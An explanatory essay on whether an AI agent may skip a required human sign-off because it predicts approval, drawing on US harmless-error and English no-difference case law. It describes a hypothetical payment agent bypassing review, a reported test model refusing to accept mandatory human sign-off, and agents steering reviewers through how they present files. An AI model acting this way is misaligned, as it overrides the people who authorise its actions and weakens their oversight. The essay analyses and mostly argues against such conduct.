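# Should predicted futility ever justify skipping an oversight step for AI?

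## What does it mean to skip a review because it would change nothing?

An oversight step is a required point at which a person, or a check answerable to a person, can stop or change what an AI system is about to do. Companies apply these steps to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone by operating other software, for example to send messages, edit files or move money. Many reviews end in approval, and an agent that has been through many reviews may be able to predict the result of the next. Predicted futility is a forecast, made before a review, that the review would not change the outcome. It is a new question for AI whether such a forecast could ever justify skipping the review, but judges have long dealt with a similar argument. Under a harmless-error rule, a court lets a decision stand despite a legal error because the error did not affect the result.

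### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order and prepares the bank transfer, which a reviewer in the finance department must sign off before it goes out. One afternoon an invoice arrives from a firm that the company has paid every month for years, and the amount matches the order. The agent predicts from the log of all earlier sign-offs that the reviewer would approve the transfer. But the reviewer is in a meeting until five, and waiting would forfeit a discount for paying today.

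Existing products come close to this. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that takes invoices from a mailbox, matches them to known vendors and drafts the bookkeeping entry. It never posts an invoice without explicit human approval, and it does not make payments. According to Microsoft's *Supervise agent activities*, the agent pauses for approval while a person reviews the fields it filled in, and an orange icon marks those where its confidence is low. When the person presses "Done", the software records their name and the date. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the payments company BILL, with Visa and Billtrust, launched a live pilot in which agents go further and pay already approved invoices through suppliers' own portals.

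### The argument for skipping

The case for letting the manufacturer's agent go ahead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A review that cannot change the decision has no value.
2. The agent can tell which reviews those are.
3. Skipping such a review loses nothing else.
4. So the agent may skip it.

Premise 1 rests on a sensible idea, that limited human attention should go where it can change the result. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) develops this idea for peer review of scientific papers. A language model first scores a paper on several aspects, a selection rule then picks which of those aspects to put to a human reviewer, and the reviewer's answers feed into the final prediction. Few people would object to rationing effort this way. But the premise is about a review that *cannot* change the decision, and a forecast can show only that a review *probably would not*. If the finance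 reviewer rejects one payment in several hundred, each review is very likely to end in approval, but any of them could still stop a transfer. The value of that chance depends on the odds and on the cost of a wrong payment.

Premise 2 requires the agent to be right about this invoice, not just right on average, even if this is one of the rare invoices that only look ordinary.

Premise 3 is the easiest to overlook. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, separates two reasons an agent might stop to ask. It may be missing a fact, such as which of two identically named files the user means, or it may be missing permission, such as permission to permanently delete a file. An agent can have every fact and still lack permission. If the manufacturer's sign-off exists only to inform the agent, a good enough forecast makes it redundant. But if the sign-off authorises the transfer, predicting that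 the manufacturer would approve doesn't give the agent permission to go ahead.

Pochampally also tested how ten models behave at this boundary, using 156 short scenarios. Every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The gap arose when the user's instructions were ambiguous. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they followed them almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%. This is encouraging for the manufacturer, whose rule is explicit. But measuring whether models follow a written policy doesn't show whether they would follow it when they confidently expect approval.

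At least one language model has made much of the futility argument in a test. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) describes training models on different written "constitutions" and then having another model, playing a colleague, press them to give up some power they held. In one exchange, the trained model acts as a law firm's document-review agent and decides which documents are privileged, meaning that the firm may withhold them from the other side. The managing partner has authorized it to work without sign-off on each document. Junior lawyers spot-check about 2% of its decisions and agree with 99.1% of those they check. The other model, playing a partner, suggests requiring human sign-off on every privilege decision, gives a deliberately weak reason, and asks for the best case against it. The trained model replies that 99.1% agreement means human review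 is "not meaningfully altering outcomes". When the partner says that sign-off may become the firm's policy, the trained model refuses to comply.

The scene is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had trained this model on a constitution that prizes autonomy, the partner invited the argument, and the agent was resisting a new step, whereas the supplier agent would be skipping an existing one. The reasoning still deserves attention because a sensible employee might say the same thing. One matter in the scenario had 412,000 documents, so a 0.9% disagreement rate would mean about 3,700 disagreements. The agent could also quote a 99.1% agreement rate only because humans had spot-checked its work.

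### When the reviewer would approve and the payment is still wrong

"The review would change nothing" can mean two things. Verdict futility means the reviewer would approve the action whether or not it is right. Merits futility means a careful reviewer would find nothing wrong with the action.

Suppose a fraudster posing as the supplier persuaded a clerk to change the bank details on file a week before the invoice arrived. The invoice is genuine and the amount matches the order. The reviewer compares the amount with the order, as always, and doesn't look at the account number. The agent's forecast of approval is therefore correct, and the money goes to the fraudster. Verdict futility holds here, but merits futility fails because a careful review, with one call to the supplier's old phone number, would have stopped the payment.

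The reverse can also happen. Suppose the payment is right in every detail but includes a new freight surcharge, and the reviewer would have held it back to query the charge. A careful review would have found nothing wrong, but an agent that pays anyway has overridden a person who would have stopped it.

Past sign-offs help predict a reviewer's verdict, but they are evidence of the work's merits only to the extent that the reviewer really checks it, and that can change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's history, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Written comments per review fell by 22% between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval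 of human-written code in the same repositories declined over the period, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

So an agent that always predicted the reviewer would not formally request changes would have been right about 89% of the time early on and 94% later. The approval log alone can't show whether the code improved or the reviewers became habituated. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the pattern best, but they had no direct measure of code quality and cannot rule out that the agents got better and the reviewers sensibly relaxed.

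The agent can also influence the verdict it is forecasting. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) warns that disengaged users approve with less care, and that an agent with aims contrary to theirs could gradually lead them to approve risky actions. Even a well-behaved supplier agent has this influence, because it prepares the file the reviewer reads. If the file leads with the matching amount and leaves the changed account number on page three, approval becomes easier to predict.

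### Excusing a missed step and permitting it

Suppose the agent pays the genuine invoice, to the right account, without the sign-off. The company's auditor later notices the missing sign-off, checks the invoice, the order and the bank record, and concludes that the payment was correct. The company lets the payment stand. This is an excuse after the fact, because the company decides only afterward that the missed step need not be corrected. The sign-off rule has not changed, the agent still broke it, and the company may well decide to restrict the agent.

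A licence in advance is permission, given before acting, to leave out a step. If the agent had held one, skipping the step would have broken no rule. The futility argument concludes that the agent should have such a licence ("the agent may skip it"), but much of its appeal comes from cases like the auditor's, where it seems silly to undo a correct payment because a signature is missing. Someone can excuse the missing step in every such case and still refuse to give permission in advance.

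The two also differ in who makes the judgment. The auditor, like an appeal court, stands outside the transaction and works from a record of what happened. The federal harmless-error statute, published on GovInfo, has a court give judgment "after an examination of the record". An agent that skips a review it predicts would be futile is the party under review, and it decides before there is any record of what the reviewer would have done. Finance departments have long kept these roles separate. A federal statute, also on GovInfo, bars officials who pay out money from auditing the payment vouchers they are responsible for. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) describes the main danger of finance agents as the loss of this separation, because one AI that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines under a single identity the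 powers that companies used to divide.

Repeatedly excusing a violation can lead people to treat it as permitted. The Appeal's *Harmless Error*, a critical account of the doctrine by a public defender, describes a Washington State prosecutor whose office kept asking witnesses whether another witness was lying, a question the rules forbid. When a judge asked why, the prosecutor replied, "It's always been found to be harmless." The court's opinion denied that judges condone such conduct, but upheld the conviction. An AI agent with access to the auditor's past decisions could reason the same way, predicting that the reviewer would approve and that the auditor would forgive the skipped review.

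### Who does the skipping

An agent that skips a sign-off because it predicts the sign-off would change nothing is doing something different from an overseer who abolishes the sign-off or assigns it to someone else. From the outside, all three can look like "less human review".

In the supplier example, the agent acts on its own forecast. The company's rule still applies, and nobody with authority over the rule has agreed to an exception.

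Suppose instead that the finance director decides that payments under $200 to long-standing suppliers need no sign-off. The overseer has then dropped the step for one class of payments. Ordinary software allows this. Microsoft lets users of its invoice agent skip an automatic email-verification step for speed. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which coding agents help run scientific computations, users can turn off confirmation for routine commands, but under the default setting submitting a computation always requires the user's confirmation. Writing to files outside the user's project areas requires it too, since an agent that could freely edit its own configuration could change its permissions, which are for the user to decide.

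US agencies may likewise check a statistical sample of payment vouchers when the agency head judges that this will save money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, wrote in 2003 that the arrangement covered vouchers of up to $2,500, and that each agency had to set its own limit within that ceiling, based on a cost-benefit analysis of its checking. The person making the payment had no say in which vouchers were fully examined.

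An overseer's rule can also use the agent's forecast as an input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula that requires an agent to escalate to a person if its estimated probability of success falls below a set threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its spending limit. A person has set the threshold and decided where the forecast counts. The guide lists purchases as irreversible, so an agent that is 99.9% confident of success must still ask before making one.

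Finally, the director might keep the check but change who performs it, such as by having a second AI system read every payment and pass the doubtful ones to the finance department. Leading AI companies already do something like this with their internal agents. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding-agent runs are escalated for review. The companies themselves chose to put AI monitors in front of the human reviewers, so these tiny fractions do not show agents evading review. Whether the new check still counts as oversight depends on whether it can stop or alter the action and whether a person has authority over it.

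The distinction can be hard to draw in borderline cases. If the director has waived sign-off for payments below $200, an agent might reason that the director would surely have exempted a $240 payment too. The agent is then relying on its own forecast again, this time about what the director would have decided.

### Why compare this with courts

Harmless-error law is useful here because courts have repeatedly and publicly had to decide when "it made no difference" is enough to excuse an error, who has to prove it, and which errors it can never excuse. Appellate judges, like an agent predicting the outcome of a review, have to guess at someone else's verdict. They did not attend the trial and cannot question the jurors, so they "may only speculate" about the difference an error made, as Edwards (2024) puts it in *A Scientific Framework for Analyzing the Harmfulness of Trial Errors*. The distinction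 between the verdict and the merits also arises in these cases. *Harmless Errors* (2026) observes that direct appeals rarely address whether the convicted person is actually innocent.

The comparison is imperfect, and the differences are mostly reasons to be more careful about the agent. A court looks back at a trial that has happened, whereas the supplier agent has to predict a decision that hasn't been made. The court also hears from two opposing sides and gives reasons that others can attack, while the agent hears from nobody who wants the payment stopped and need not explain itself before the money moves. The agent does have one advantage, since it may have thousands of past decisions by the same reviewer, and a judge has no such record for a jury that sat once. A main justification for harmless-error rules, as The Appeal notes while disputing it, is the time and expense of a retrial,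 but the agent would only have to wait until the finance reviewer's meeting ends at five.

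## What do harmless-error rules excuse, and what do they refuse to excuse?

Harmless-error rules began as a reaction against appeal courts that excused almost nothing. In 1908 the Supreme Court of Missouri reversed a rape conviction because the indictment called the crime an offense "against the peace and dignity of state", when the state constitution required "of the state". Judge Harry Edwards (1995), in *To Err Is Human, but Not Always Harmless*, calls the case an infamous example of what appeals were like then.

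English judges were just as strict. *The Riddle of Harmless Error Revisited* (Greabe, 2016) describes how Parliament passed laws in 1873 and 1907 to stop judges from reversing over errors that had caused no injustice, and the judges largely ignored both. English law barred a second trial once an appeal court had reversed a criminal conviction, so a convicted defendant could go free over a harmless error. American courts did hold second trials, which gave defense lawyers a reason to plant errors in the first trial.

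In 1919 Congress told federal courts to disregard "technical errors" that did not affect anyone's "substantial rights", and by 1926 eighteen states had passed similar laws. According to Wetmore, in *Harmless Errors Are Harming Our Courts’ Integrity*, judges kept reversing at a high rate for another twenty years. Congress had not explained how to tell a technical error from one that mattered.

### Three tests

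The first full explanation of harmless error came in the Supreme Court's *Kotteakos et al. v. United States* (1946). A broker named Simon Brown had helped many people get government-insured home-improvement loans with false applications. Prosecutors charged 32 of them with a single conspiracy, although the evidence showed at least eight separate ones, connected only through Brown. The trial judge told the jury that it could hold any conspirator's words and acts against all the others. The appeal court agreed that the judge was wrong to treat this as one conspiracy, but upheld the convictions because guilt was "so manifest".

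The Supreme Court reversed. Under its test, a judge asks whether the error substantially influenced the jury's decision. If the judge can't say "with fair assurance" that it didn't, or is left in grave doubt, the conviction must be overturned. The burden depends on the kind of error. A defendant who complains of a technical error has to show that it did harm, but if an error would naturally do harm, the side defending the verdict has to justify keeping it. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, acknowledged that it had worded the test inconsistently, with some versions more demanding than others.

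The Supreme Court set a stricter test for constitutional errors in *Chapman v. California* (1967). Ruth Chapman and Thomas Teale were on trial for robbing, kidnapping and murdering a bartender, and neither testified. The prosecutor repeatedly told the jury that the defendants' silence pointed to guilt. Soon after the trial, the Supreme Court ruled in another case that prosecutors may not argue this. California's highest court still upheld the convictions because it saw no "miscarriage of justice".

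Chapman and Teale asked the Supreme Court to rule that every constitutional error requires reversal. The Court declined because some errors are too small to matter, but it held that the side that benefited from a constitutional error must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. California couldn't prove this. Its evidence was reasonably strong, but fair-minded jurors who had not heard the prosecutor's comments might have acquitted.

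The third test applies when a prisoner whose state appeals have failed asks a federal court for a writ of habeas corpus, an order that can undo an unlawful imprisonment. In *Brecht v. Abrahamson* (1993), the Supreme Court decided that at this stage judges should ask only the milder *Kotteakos* question, even about a constitutional error, and that the prisoner must show "actual prejudice". Two years later, as Judge Edwards recounts, the Court added that a federal judge in grave doubt about an error's effect must not call it harmless, so real uncertainty still favors the prisoner.

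### One error under two tests

*Brecht* shows how the choice of test can matter. Todd Brecht shot his brother-in-law and claimed at trial, for the first time, that the rifle had gone off when he tripped. The prosecutor was free to point out that Brecht had said nothing about an accident to the policeman who found his car in a ditch, or to the man who then gave him a ride. But the prosecutor also used the silence Brecht kept after officials had warned him of his right to remain silent. The Constitution forbids that, because the warning implies that silence will carry no penalty. The forbidden remarks took up less than two pages of a 900-page transcript.

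Under *Chapman*, the state has to rule out any reasonable possibility that those remarks helped convict Brecht. The federal trial court thought it couldn't. Brecht's defense depended on whether jurors believed him, and the remarks attacked his credibility. Under *Kotteakos*, a judge asks only whether the remarks substantially influenced the verdict. The Supreme Court found they had not, because the jury had properly heard much the same point about Brecht's earlier silence and the other evidence was weighty. Someone could consistently accept both conclusions if they thought the remarks might have mattered a little but probably not much.

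Wisconsin's highest court had also applied *Chapman* to these remarks, though, and found them harmless beyond a reasonable doubt. The US Supreme Court was the sixth court to consider whether the error required a reversal, and the first five had disagreed. The split shows that judges with a full transcript and the same legal test can reach opposite answers about a few minutes of a four-day trial, but not how often they do, because cases that get this far are unusually contested. Wetmore reports that scholars see little difference in how courts apply the various tests in practice, which suggests that the judge's approach to the evidence may matter more than the official standard.

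### Did the error matter, or was the defendant guilty anyway?

Judge Edwards illustrates two rival approaches with an invented murder suspect, Joe Didit. A police officer slaps and punches Didit, and the officers then leave him alone in a room until he confesses. The jury hears the confession, but it also hears from two customers who were in the shop during the killing, a man who saw Didit running nearby, and another who had seen him with a similar gun. A video shows the killer from behind, and he looks like Didit.

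Under what Edwards calls the effect-on-the-verdict approach, the appeal judges ask whether the confession influenced this jury, and it very likely did. Under the guilt-based approach, they set the confession aside and ask whether the remaining evidence proves Didit guilty. They may well conclude that it does and call the error harmless.

In *Kotteakos* the Supreme Court held that appeal judges must consider an error's effect on the verdict, judging its impact "on the minds of other men, not on one's own". *Sullivan v. Louisiana* (1993) took this reasoning further. The trial judge in a murder case had given the jury a faulty definition of reasonable doubt, and the justices held unanimously that such an error can never be harmless. They explained that a court must ask whether the verdict in the actual trial was "surely unattributable to the error". But Sullivan's jury had never found him guilty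 under the correct standard, so there was no valid verdict to assess. An appeal court could say at most that a properly instructed jury would surely have convicted him, and the justices held that this was not enough to uphold the conviction.

*Sullivan* therefore rejects the question "Would a jury have convicted without the error?" If no jury has validly decided the case, judges can answer that question only from their own view of the evidence. It is easily confused with asking how the error affected the verdict.

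The Supreme Court has not always kept to *Chapman*'s test. Two years after *Chapman*, the majority in *Harrington v. California* upheld a conviction because the case against the defendant was "so overwhelming". The dissent accused the majority of overruling *Chapman* while claiming to apply it. Wetmore argues that later statements of this kind come close to the "correct result" test that *Chapman* had rejected. Wetmore also describes a long shift from asking whether the error affected the verdict to asking whether the defendant was guilty, and cites Daniel Epps's *Harmless Errors and Substantial Rights* (2018) on the same shift.

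By 1995, Judge Edwards had the impression that he and his colleagues usually reviewed the record to see how they would have decided the case, and found errors harmless "almost automatically" when the proof of guilt seemed strong. This approach is partly a return to older habits. According to Greabe, English appeal courts before 1835 commonly upheld any judgment whose result they thought correct.

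Judges have to give some attention to guilt when they decide whether an error was harmless, because the same improper remark could change the verdict in a close case and make no difference in a lopsided one. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Kotteakos*. But judges go wrong when they treat strong evidence of guilt as proof that the error had no effect. They can be sure a defendant is guilty and still have good reason to think the jury relied on a confession that was beaten out of him. They can also be wrong about guilt, and DNA tests have since cleared some people whose trial errors courts had called harmless.

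### The case for excusing errors

Retrials are expensive and become less reliable with time. In *Brecht*, the Supreme Court pointed to fading memories, scattered witnesses, and the states' interest in treating their convictions as final. A defendant who wins a second trial ten years later might go free only because a witness has died.

Defenders of the rules also appeal to public confidence. Judge Edwards grants that many people would find it offensive to throw out Didit's conviction when Didit looks so plainly guilty. The Supreme Court has argued that people respect criminal courts more when appeals focus on whether the trial was fair rather than on the immaterial mistakes that almost every trial contains.

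Upholding a conviction despite an error can also damage confidence. If Didit's conviction stands, the officer who beat him gets what he wanted, and the prosecutor who used the confession loses nothing. Edwards worries that each use of the harmless-error doctrine erodes a legal principle a little. He also describes how the doctrine combines with another rule, that courts correct an error nobody objected to at trial only if it was "plain". Courts often tell defendants that the errors they objected to were harmless and that the errors they missed were not plain.

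Edwards draws on Judge Roger Traynor, whose 1970 book *The Riddle of Harmless Error* is still a standard work on the subject. Traynor thought that trial courts would guard against mistakes more carefully if appeal courts reversed whenever they were in doubt. But he would have let a verdict stand if it was "highly probable" that the error had not affected it. He would have applied this test to constitutional errors too, although it is easier for the prosecution to meet than the *Chapman* test. His main concern was that judges should ask whether the error affected the jury's decision and set aside their own opinion of guilt. Edwards agrees, but doubts that busy judges can do this when the evidence looks strong.

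Harmless-error rules may also make courts more willing to admit that something went wrong. Wetmore, who is otherwise critical of the doctrine, concedes that judges might be more reluctant to find errors if those errors were harder to excuse. A court that can call an error harmless can declare that the police broke the law without having to order a new trial. Similarly, if the auditor of the manufacturer's finance department had to reverse every payment that lacked a signature, even the correct ones, they might not look as hard for missing signatures.

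### Errors that courts do not weigh

For some errors, US courts do not ask what effect the error had. In *Chapman* the Supreme Court noted that some rights are so basic to a fair trial that violating them can never be harmless. The Court's three examples, as Wetmore lists them, were using a coerced confession, denying the defendant a lawyer and letting a biased judge preside.

The Supreme Court defined the current category of errors that can never be harmless in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), and it removed coerced confessions from that category. Oreste Fulminante had confessed to murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter, and Arizona's highest court held that the confession was coerced and that it could not treat such an error as harmless. A majority of a deeply divided US Supreme Court disagreed on the second point. It separated trial errors, which occur while the lawyers present the case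 to the jury, from structural errors, which affect the framework of the trial itself. A judge can weigh a wrongly admitted confession against the rest of the evidence, so it counts as a trial error. Fulminante still got a new trial because the confession had not been harmless in his case. But Wetmore reports that courts have since excused coerced confessions increasingly often, sometimes with little analysis.

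The boundary between the categories is not always easy to justify. To convict, a jury must find that the prosecution proved every element of the crime, but sometimes the trial judge forgets to mention one. In a 1996 case, Justice Scalia argued that strong evidence cannot make up for the missing finding, because letting judges supply it would "dispense with trial by jury". In *Neder v. United States* (1999), however, the Supreme Court decided that leaving an element out of the instructions can be harmless. A faulty definition of reasonable doubt, as in *Sullivan*, spoils every finding the jury makes, whereas a jury that was never asked about one element has still validly decided the others. Greabe calls the division between structural and trial errors an easily manipulated system of labels, and cites other scholars who think rulings like *Neder* undermine the jury.

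In the Supreme Court's *Weaver v. Massachusetts* (2017), the justices gave three broad reasons for treating an error as structural:

- **The right protects something other than accuracy.** Defendants may insist on representing themselves, even though this usually makes a conviction more likely. If a judge forces a lawyer on them, it is beside the point that the lawyer did a better job.
- **The effect is too hard to measure.** If a judge wrongly denies a defendant the lawyer of their choice, nobody can tell how the other lawyer would have run the case. The Court had earlier called this guessing at "what might have occurred in an alternate universe".
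- **The error always makes the trial unfair.** This is so when a court tries someone who can't afford a lawyer without providing one.

An error can be structural for more than one of these reasons, and a structural error does not always make the trial unfair. For example, Kentel Weaver was tried for a fatal shooting in Boston after confessing to it. The courtroom was so full during jury selection that an officer turned away his mother and her minister for two days. This violated his right to a public trial, which is a structural error, but his lawyer wrongly believed the closure was lawful and did not object. Weaver raised the violation five years later and lost.

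If the lawyer had objected, the judge could have opened the doors or explained why they had to stay shut. If the lawyer had also pursued the point on appeal, Weaver would generally have been entitled to a new trial without proving any harm. Weaver instead raised the closure later, as a complaint about his lawyer's performance, so the Supreme Court required him to show a reasonable probability of a different outcome. It assumed for this case that showing the trial was fundamentally unfair would also be enough. Justice Breyer objected in dissent that the Court was requiring Weaver to prove the effects of these errors, even though it had classed them as structural partly because their effects are nearly impossible to prove.

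### When the whole review is missing

Suppose the manufacturer's reviewer signs off on a transfer, but the agent has accidentally left a page out of the file. This resembles a trial error because a person made a real decision, and the company can look at the missing page and ask whether it would have changed that decision.

If the agent pays without asking anyone, the *Sullivan* test can't be applied, because it asks whether the error affected the decision actually reached and nobody reached one. The agent can argue that the reviewer would have approved (verdict futility), but in *Sullivan* the Supreme Court refused to substitute a hypothetical verdict for an actual one. Or the agent can argue that the payment was correct (merits futility), which is the guilt-based approach.

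*Sullivan* doesn't govern a company finance department's sign-off rule, which is not a constitutional right. Whether the company should treat a wholly missing review the way courts treat structural errors depends on how well the reasons in *Weaver* apply.

A right can protect something other than accuracy, and so can a sign-off requirement if it exists to keep the manufacturer in control of its own money. A correct payment made without permission then violates the rule as much as an incorrect one, just as a defendant can object to a lawyer they never wanted, even an excellent one. This argument doesn't apply if the company requires sign-off only to catch mistakes. It also rarely applies to a flaw within a review, because a reviewer who saw an incomplete file still made the decision. It would apply if the agent hid the missing page to get approval.

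The effect of skipping a review is harder to measure for some reviews than for others. If the reviewer only compares the invoice with the order, anyone can repeat the comparison afterward. But if a good reviewer might notice an odd account number and phone the supplier, the company can't reconstruct what would have happened.

Sometimes the company can hold the review late. In *Waller v. Georgia*, which the Supreme Court discussed in *Weaver*, a judge had wrongly closed a pretrial hearing about evidence. The Court in *Waller* ordered a new, open hearing, with no new trial if the hearing led to the same result. A finance reviewer could likewise check the payment the next morning. This works best if the bank can still recall the money.

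The claim that the error always produces unfairness fits worst. If the right supplier receives the right amount, nobody has been treated unfairly because of the missing signature. The claim would be more convincing if the review were a person's only chance to be heard, for example before an AI system cut off their welfare benefits. So a company has reason to treat a skipped review as structural when the review exists to give permission, or when nobody can work out later what the reviewer would have found, but not in every case.

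Greabe proposes that courts drop the division between trial and structural errors, but still be able to set aside a conviction on a further ground, intentional misconduct by officials, even if it probably did not affect the result. The present tests look mainly at effects, so courts applying them can treat a deliberate violation the same as an honest mistake. Greabe's proposal bears on an agent that skips a review because it predicts approval, since the agent knows about the step and chooses to omit it.

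Weaver's case also shows the importance of a timely objection. His mother knew she had been turned away, and she told his lawyer while there was still time to open the courtroom. But when an agent skips a sign-off, the reviewer may not know there was anything to sign, in which case nobody can object until an auditor finds the omission.

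## What proof do courts require that a missing step made no difference?

When an auditor discovers that an AI agent paid a supplier without the required sign-off, someone has to show whether the sign-off would have mattered. English judges face the same problem in judicial review, the procedure for asking a court whether a public body acted lawfully. If the body acted unlawfully, they normally quash (cancel) its decision, and it usually has to decide again. But they leave the decision in place if they are sure enough that the error made no difference.

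### From "inevitably" to "highly likely"

English judges used to need near certainty that a missing step had made no difference. In the Court of Appeal's *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), Lord Justice Singh summarised this older rule, which comes from the 1988 case *Simplex*. A judge could refuse a remedy on this ground only if the public body would inevitably have made the same decision. The claimant did not have to show that the body would have decided differently, or even that it probably would have.

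Parliament loosened the rule for claims filed from April 2015 by adding section 31(2A) to the Senior Courts Act 1981. The Court of Appeal explained in *Plan B Earth* (2020) that this no-difference test departs from *Simplex* in three ways. First, judges used to be able to choose whether to refuse a remedy, but now they must refuse one if the test is met, unless they certify that there are reasons of "exceptional public interest" for granting it. Second, the same result need only be "highly likely", not inevitable. Third, the result need not be identical, as long as it would not have been "substantially different" for the claimant.

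The judges in *Plan B Earth* added that the threshold was still high, but nobody has put a number on it. The High Court later placed it somewhere between the civil standard of proof (more likely than not) and the criminal one. In the Court of Appeal's *Bradbury CA Judgment* (2025), Lord Justice Lewis doubted that this was correct or helpful, but offered no alternative.

Judges ask whether a missed step would have made a difference only after deciding that missing it made the decision unlawful. In the Court of Appeal's *Greenfields (IOW) Limited v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), Lewis said this depends mainly on the step's purpose. Some steps are strict requirements. For example, a business tenant who misses the deadline for a notice extending the lease loses the right to extend it, however little harm the delay did. For most steps, judges look at whether the public body achieved the step's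 purpose in some other way and whether anyone lost out.

### Three appeals in 2025

Rosalind Bradbury challenged planning permission for two roofs over sheep-handling yards in the Brecon Beacons, a national park in Wales. The farm lies in the catchment of the River Wye, which was polluted with phosphates, partly from manure. The law required the park's planning committee to consider an assessment of each roof's effect on the river before granting permission. In March 2023 the committee voted without seeing the assessments, which were still drafts. An official signed them off later that day.

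The Court of Appeal agreed with Bradbury that this was unlawful but refused her a remedy. The finished assessments concluded that the roofs would not harm the river if the permission carried certain conditions, such as following a drainage plan and never housing livestock in the new buildings. The committee had already imposed those conditions. Bradbury argued that members of the public who read the assessments might have pressed for tougher conditions, such as a cap on the number of sheep. But objectors had been complaining about the number of sheep for years, and the missing assessments had not stopped them from doing so again. Lewis called the idea that the committee would have imposed other conditions "pure speculation".

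On the same day, the court reached the opposite result in *Greenfields*. The Isle of Wight Council had permitted 473 homes in Ryde, on the understanding that the developer would help pay to improve two road junctions. The law required the council to put its agreement with the developer on a public register before issuing the permission, but it never did. Residents learned only afterward that the developer would pay £406,359, when its own estimate for the work had been about £777,000.

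The council's barrister argued that publishing the agreement would have changed nothing, because contributions from two other housing developments would bring the total to £776,043. The Court of Appeal was not persuaded, since other documents put the cost at about £1.3 million or £1.36 million, and a development that the council had expected to contribute £584,355 had lost its planning permission. The judges could not tell what the council would have done if residents had pointed out these problems, so they did not refuse a remedy. According to FTB Chambers' *Court of Appeal Quashes in Greenfields v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the court confirmed later that month that the permission should be quashed.

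The BBC's *Plan for over 400 homes on farmland given consent* reports that the council has since approved the homes again and was expected to publish a revised draft agreement for residents to comment on. The second approval therefore doesn't prove that the missing step was pointless. The residents had lost the chance to comment on the developer's contribution, which the council could change without refusing the homes.

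The two cases differ in what people would have learned from the missing document. In *Greenfields*, the size of the payment was new information, and nobody could object to a figure they had never seen. Bradbury could not identify anything in the assessments that would have given objectors a new argument.

Jeanell Hippolyte applied to settle in Britain under the Windrush Scheme, which helps long-settled Commonwealth citizens and some of their children to prove or obtain their immigration status. Her father had moved to Britain from St Lucia in 1956. She first arrived in 2000, aged 17, and met every condition except having lived in Britain continuously since then. The Home Secretary had a general power to make exceptions but unlawfully failed to consider using it for her.

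The High Court judge nevertheless refused a remedy. He accepted that no official had given evidence of what the Home Secretary would have decided, but thought he could infer it from the documents. He concluded that the Home Secretary would very probably have told Hippolyte to raise her ties to Britain and her children's needs in a separate family application. The Court of Appeal pointed out that Hippolyte fell far short of qualifying for that route. The judge also failed to address her main argument, that the residence condition was a stand-in for close ties to Britain and she could show those ties in other ways.

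The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal. Singh said that judges should be especially careful when an official has not exercised a discretion at all, as opposed to exercising it but overlooking something relevant. This is close to the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Sullivan*, where there was no valid verdict whose causes a judge could examine. Hippolyte had won only the right to have the Home Secretary consider an exception, and Singh warned that she might well be refused again.

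Jackson, in *The “highly likely” test under s.31(2A) of the Senior Courts Act*, calls this the first time an appeal court has reversed a refusal of a remedy under the no-difference test. The Administrative Court Blog's *First appellate reversal of “no substantial difference” finding* (2025) makes the same claim more cautiously. The claim is true only of refusals of a remedy. Claimants also need a judge's permission to bring a judicial review, and a nearly identical test applies at that stage. Seven months earlier, in *Greenfields*, the Court of Appeal had held that a judge was wrong to refuse permission under that test.

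### Can judges avoid predicting?

In both *Bradbury* and *Greenfields*, Lewis wrote that judges should assess the effect of the error on the decision the public body actually made, rather than try to predict what it might have done without the error. He worried that a judge who starts predicting will end up asking what a sensible public body would do, and then answer with their own view of the merits.

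Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with section 31(2A), which requires a judge to consider what the outcome would have been if the unlawful conduct "had not occurred". Lewis answered that hypothetical question in *Bradbury*, reasoning that the committee "would have had" the assessments and would have granted the same permission.

The distinction makes more sense as a rule about evidence. In *Bradbury* the judges could compare the conditions the committee imposed with those the assessments called for, and they matched. The judges didn't have to decide whether the roofs were a good idea. In *Hippolyte* there was nothing to compare, so the High Court judge had to work out for himself how much weight her family ties deserved. But the difference is one of degree, because even in *Bradbury* the judges had to assume that committee members who read the full assessments would not have wanted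 to go further than the assessments recommended.

*BUJ v Bromley* (2026) shows how much still depends on judgment. The claimant, known as BUJ, is a man in his late thirties with learning disabilities, autism and epilepsy who had attended an adult education centre in the London borough of Bromley four days a week for about fourteen years. The council did not consult him or the other 98 learners with learning difficulties and disabilities who used the centre before deciding to close it and build housing on the site.

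In January 2026 the High Court held that the council should have consulted the learners, but refused a remedy. According to Green and Rowlands (2026), in *Making a difference*, the judge reasoned that the council had explained its decision fully, that it needed both money and housing, and that nothing the learners could have told it would have changed the outcome. Their slides, written that June for other lawyers, used the ruling as an example of how a public body can rely on the no-difference test even after failing to consult.

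The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on July 10 and quashed the closure. According to the Solicitors Journal's *R (BUJ) v London Borough of Bromley*, the court noted how much the council's plans had already changed. The council had cut its list of surplus properties from twenty to fourteen and then eleven, switched from selling the site to building affordable housing there, and reduced the number of homes from fifty to forty-four. Councillors might therefore have agreed to keep some classes on the site alongside the housing. In the journal's summary, it was "possible, perhaps probable" that the council would decide the same way again, but not highly likely.

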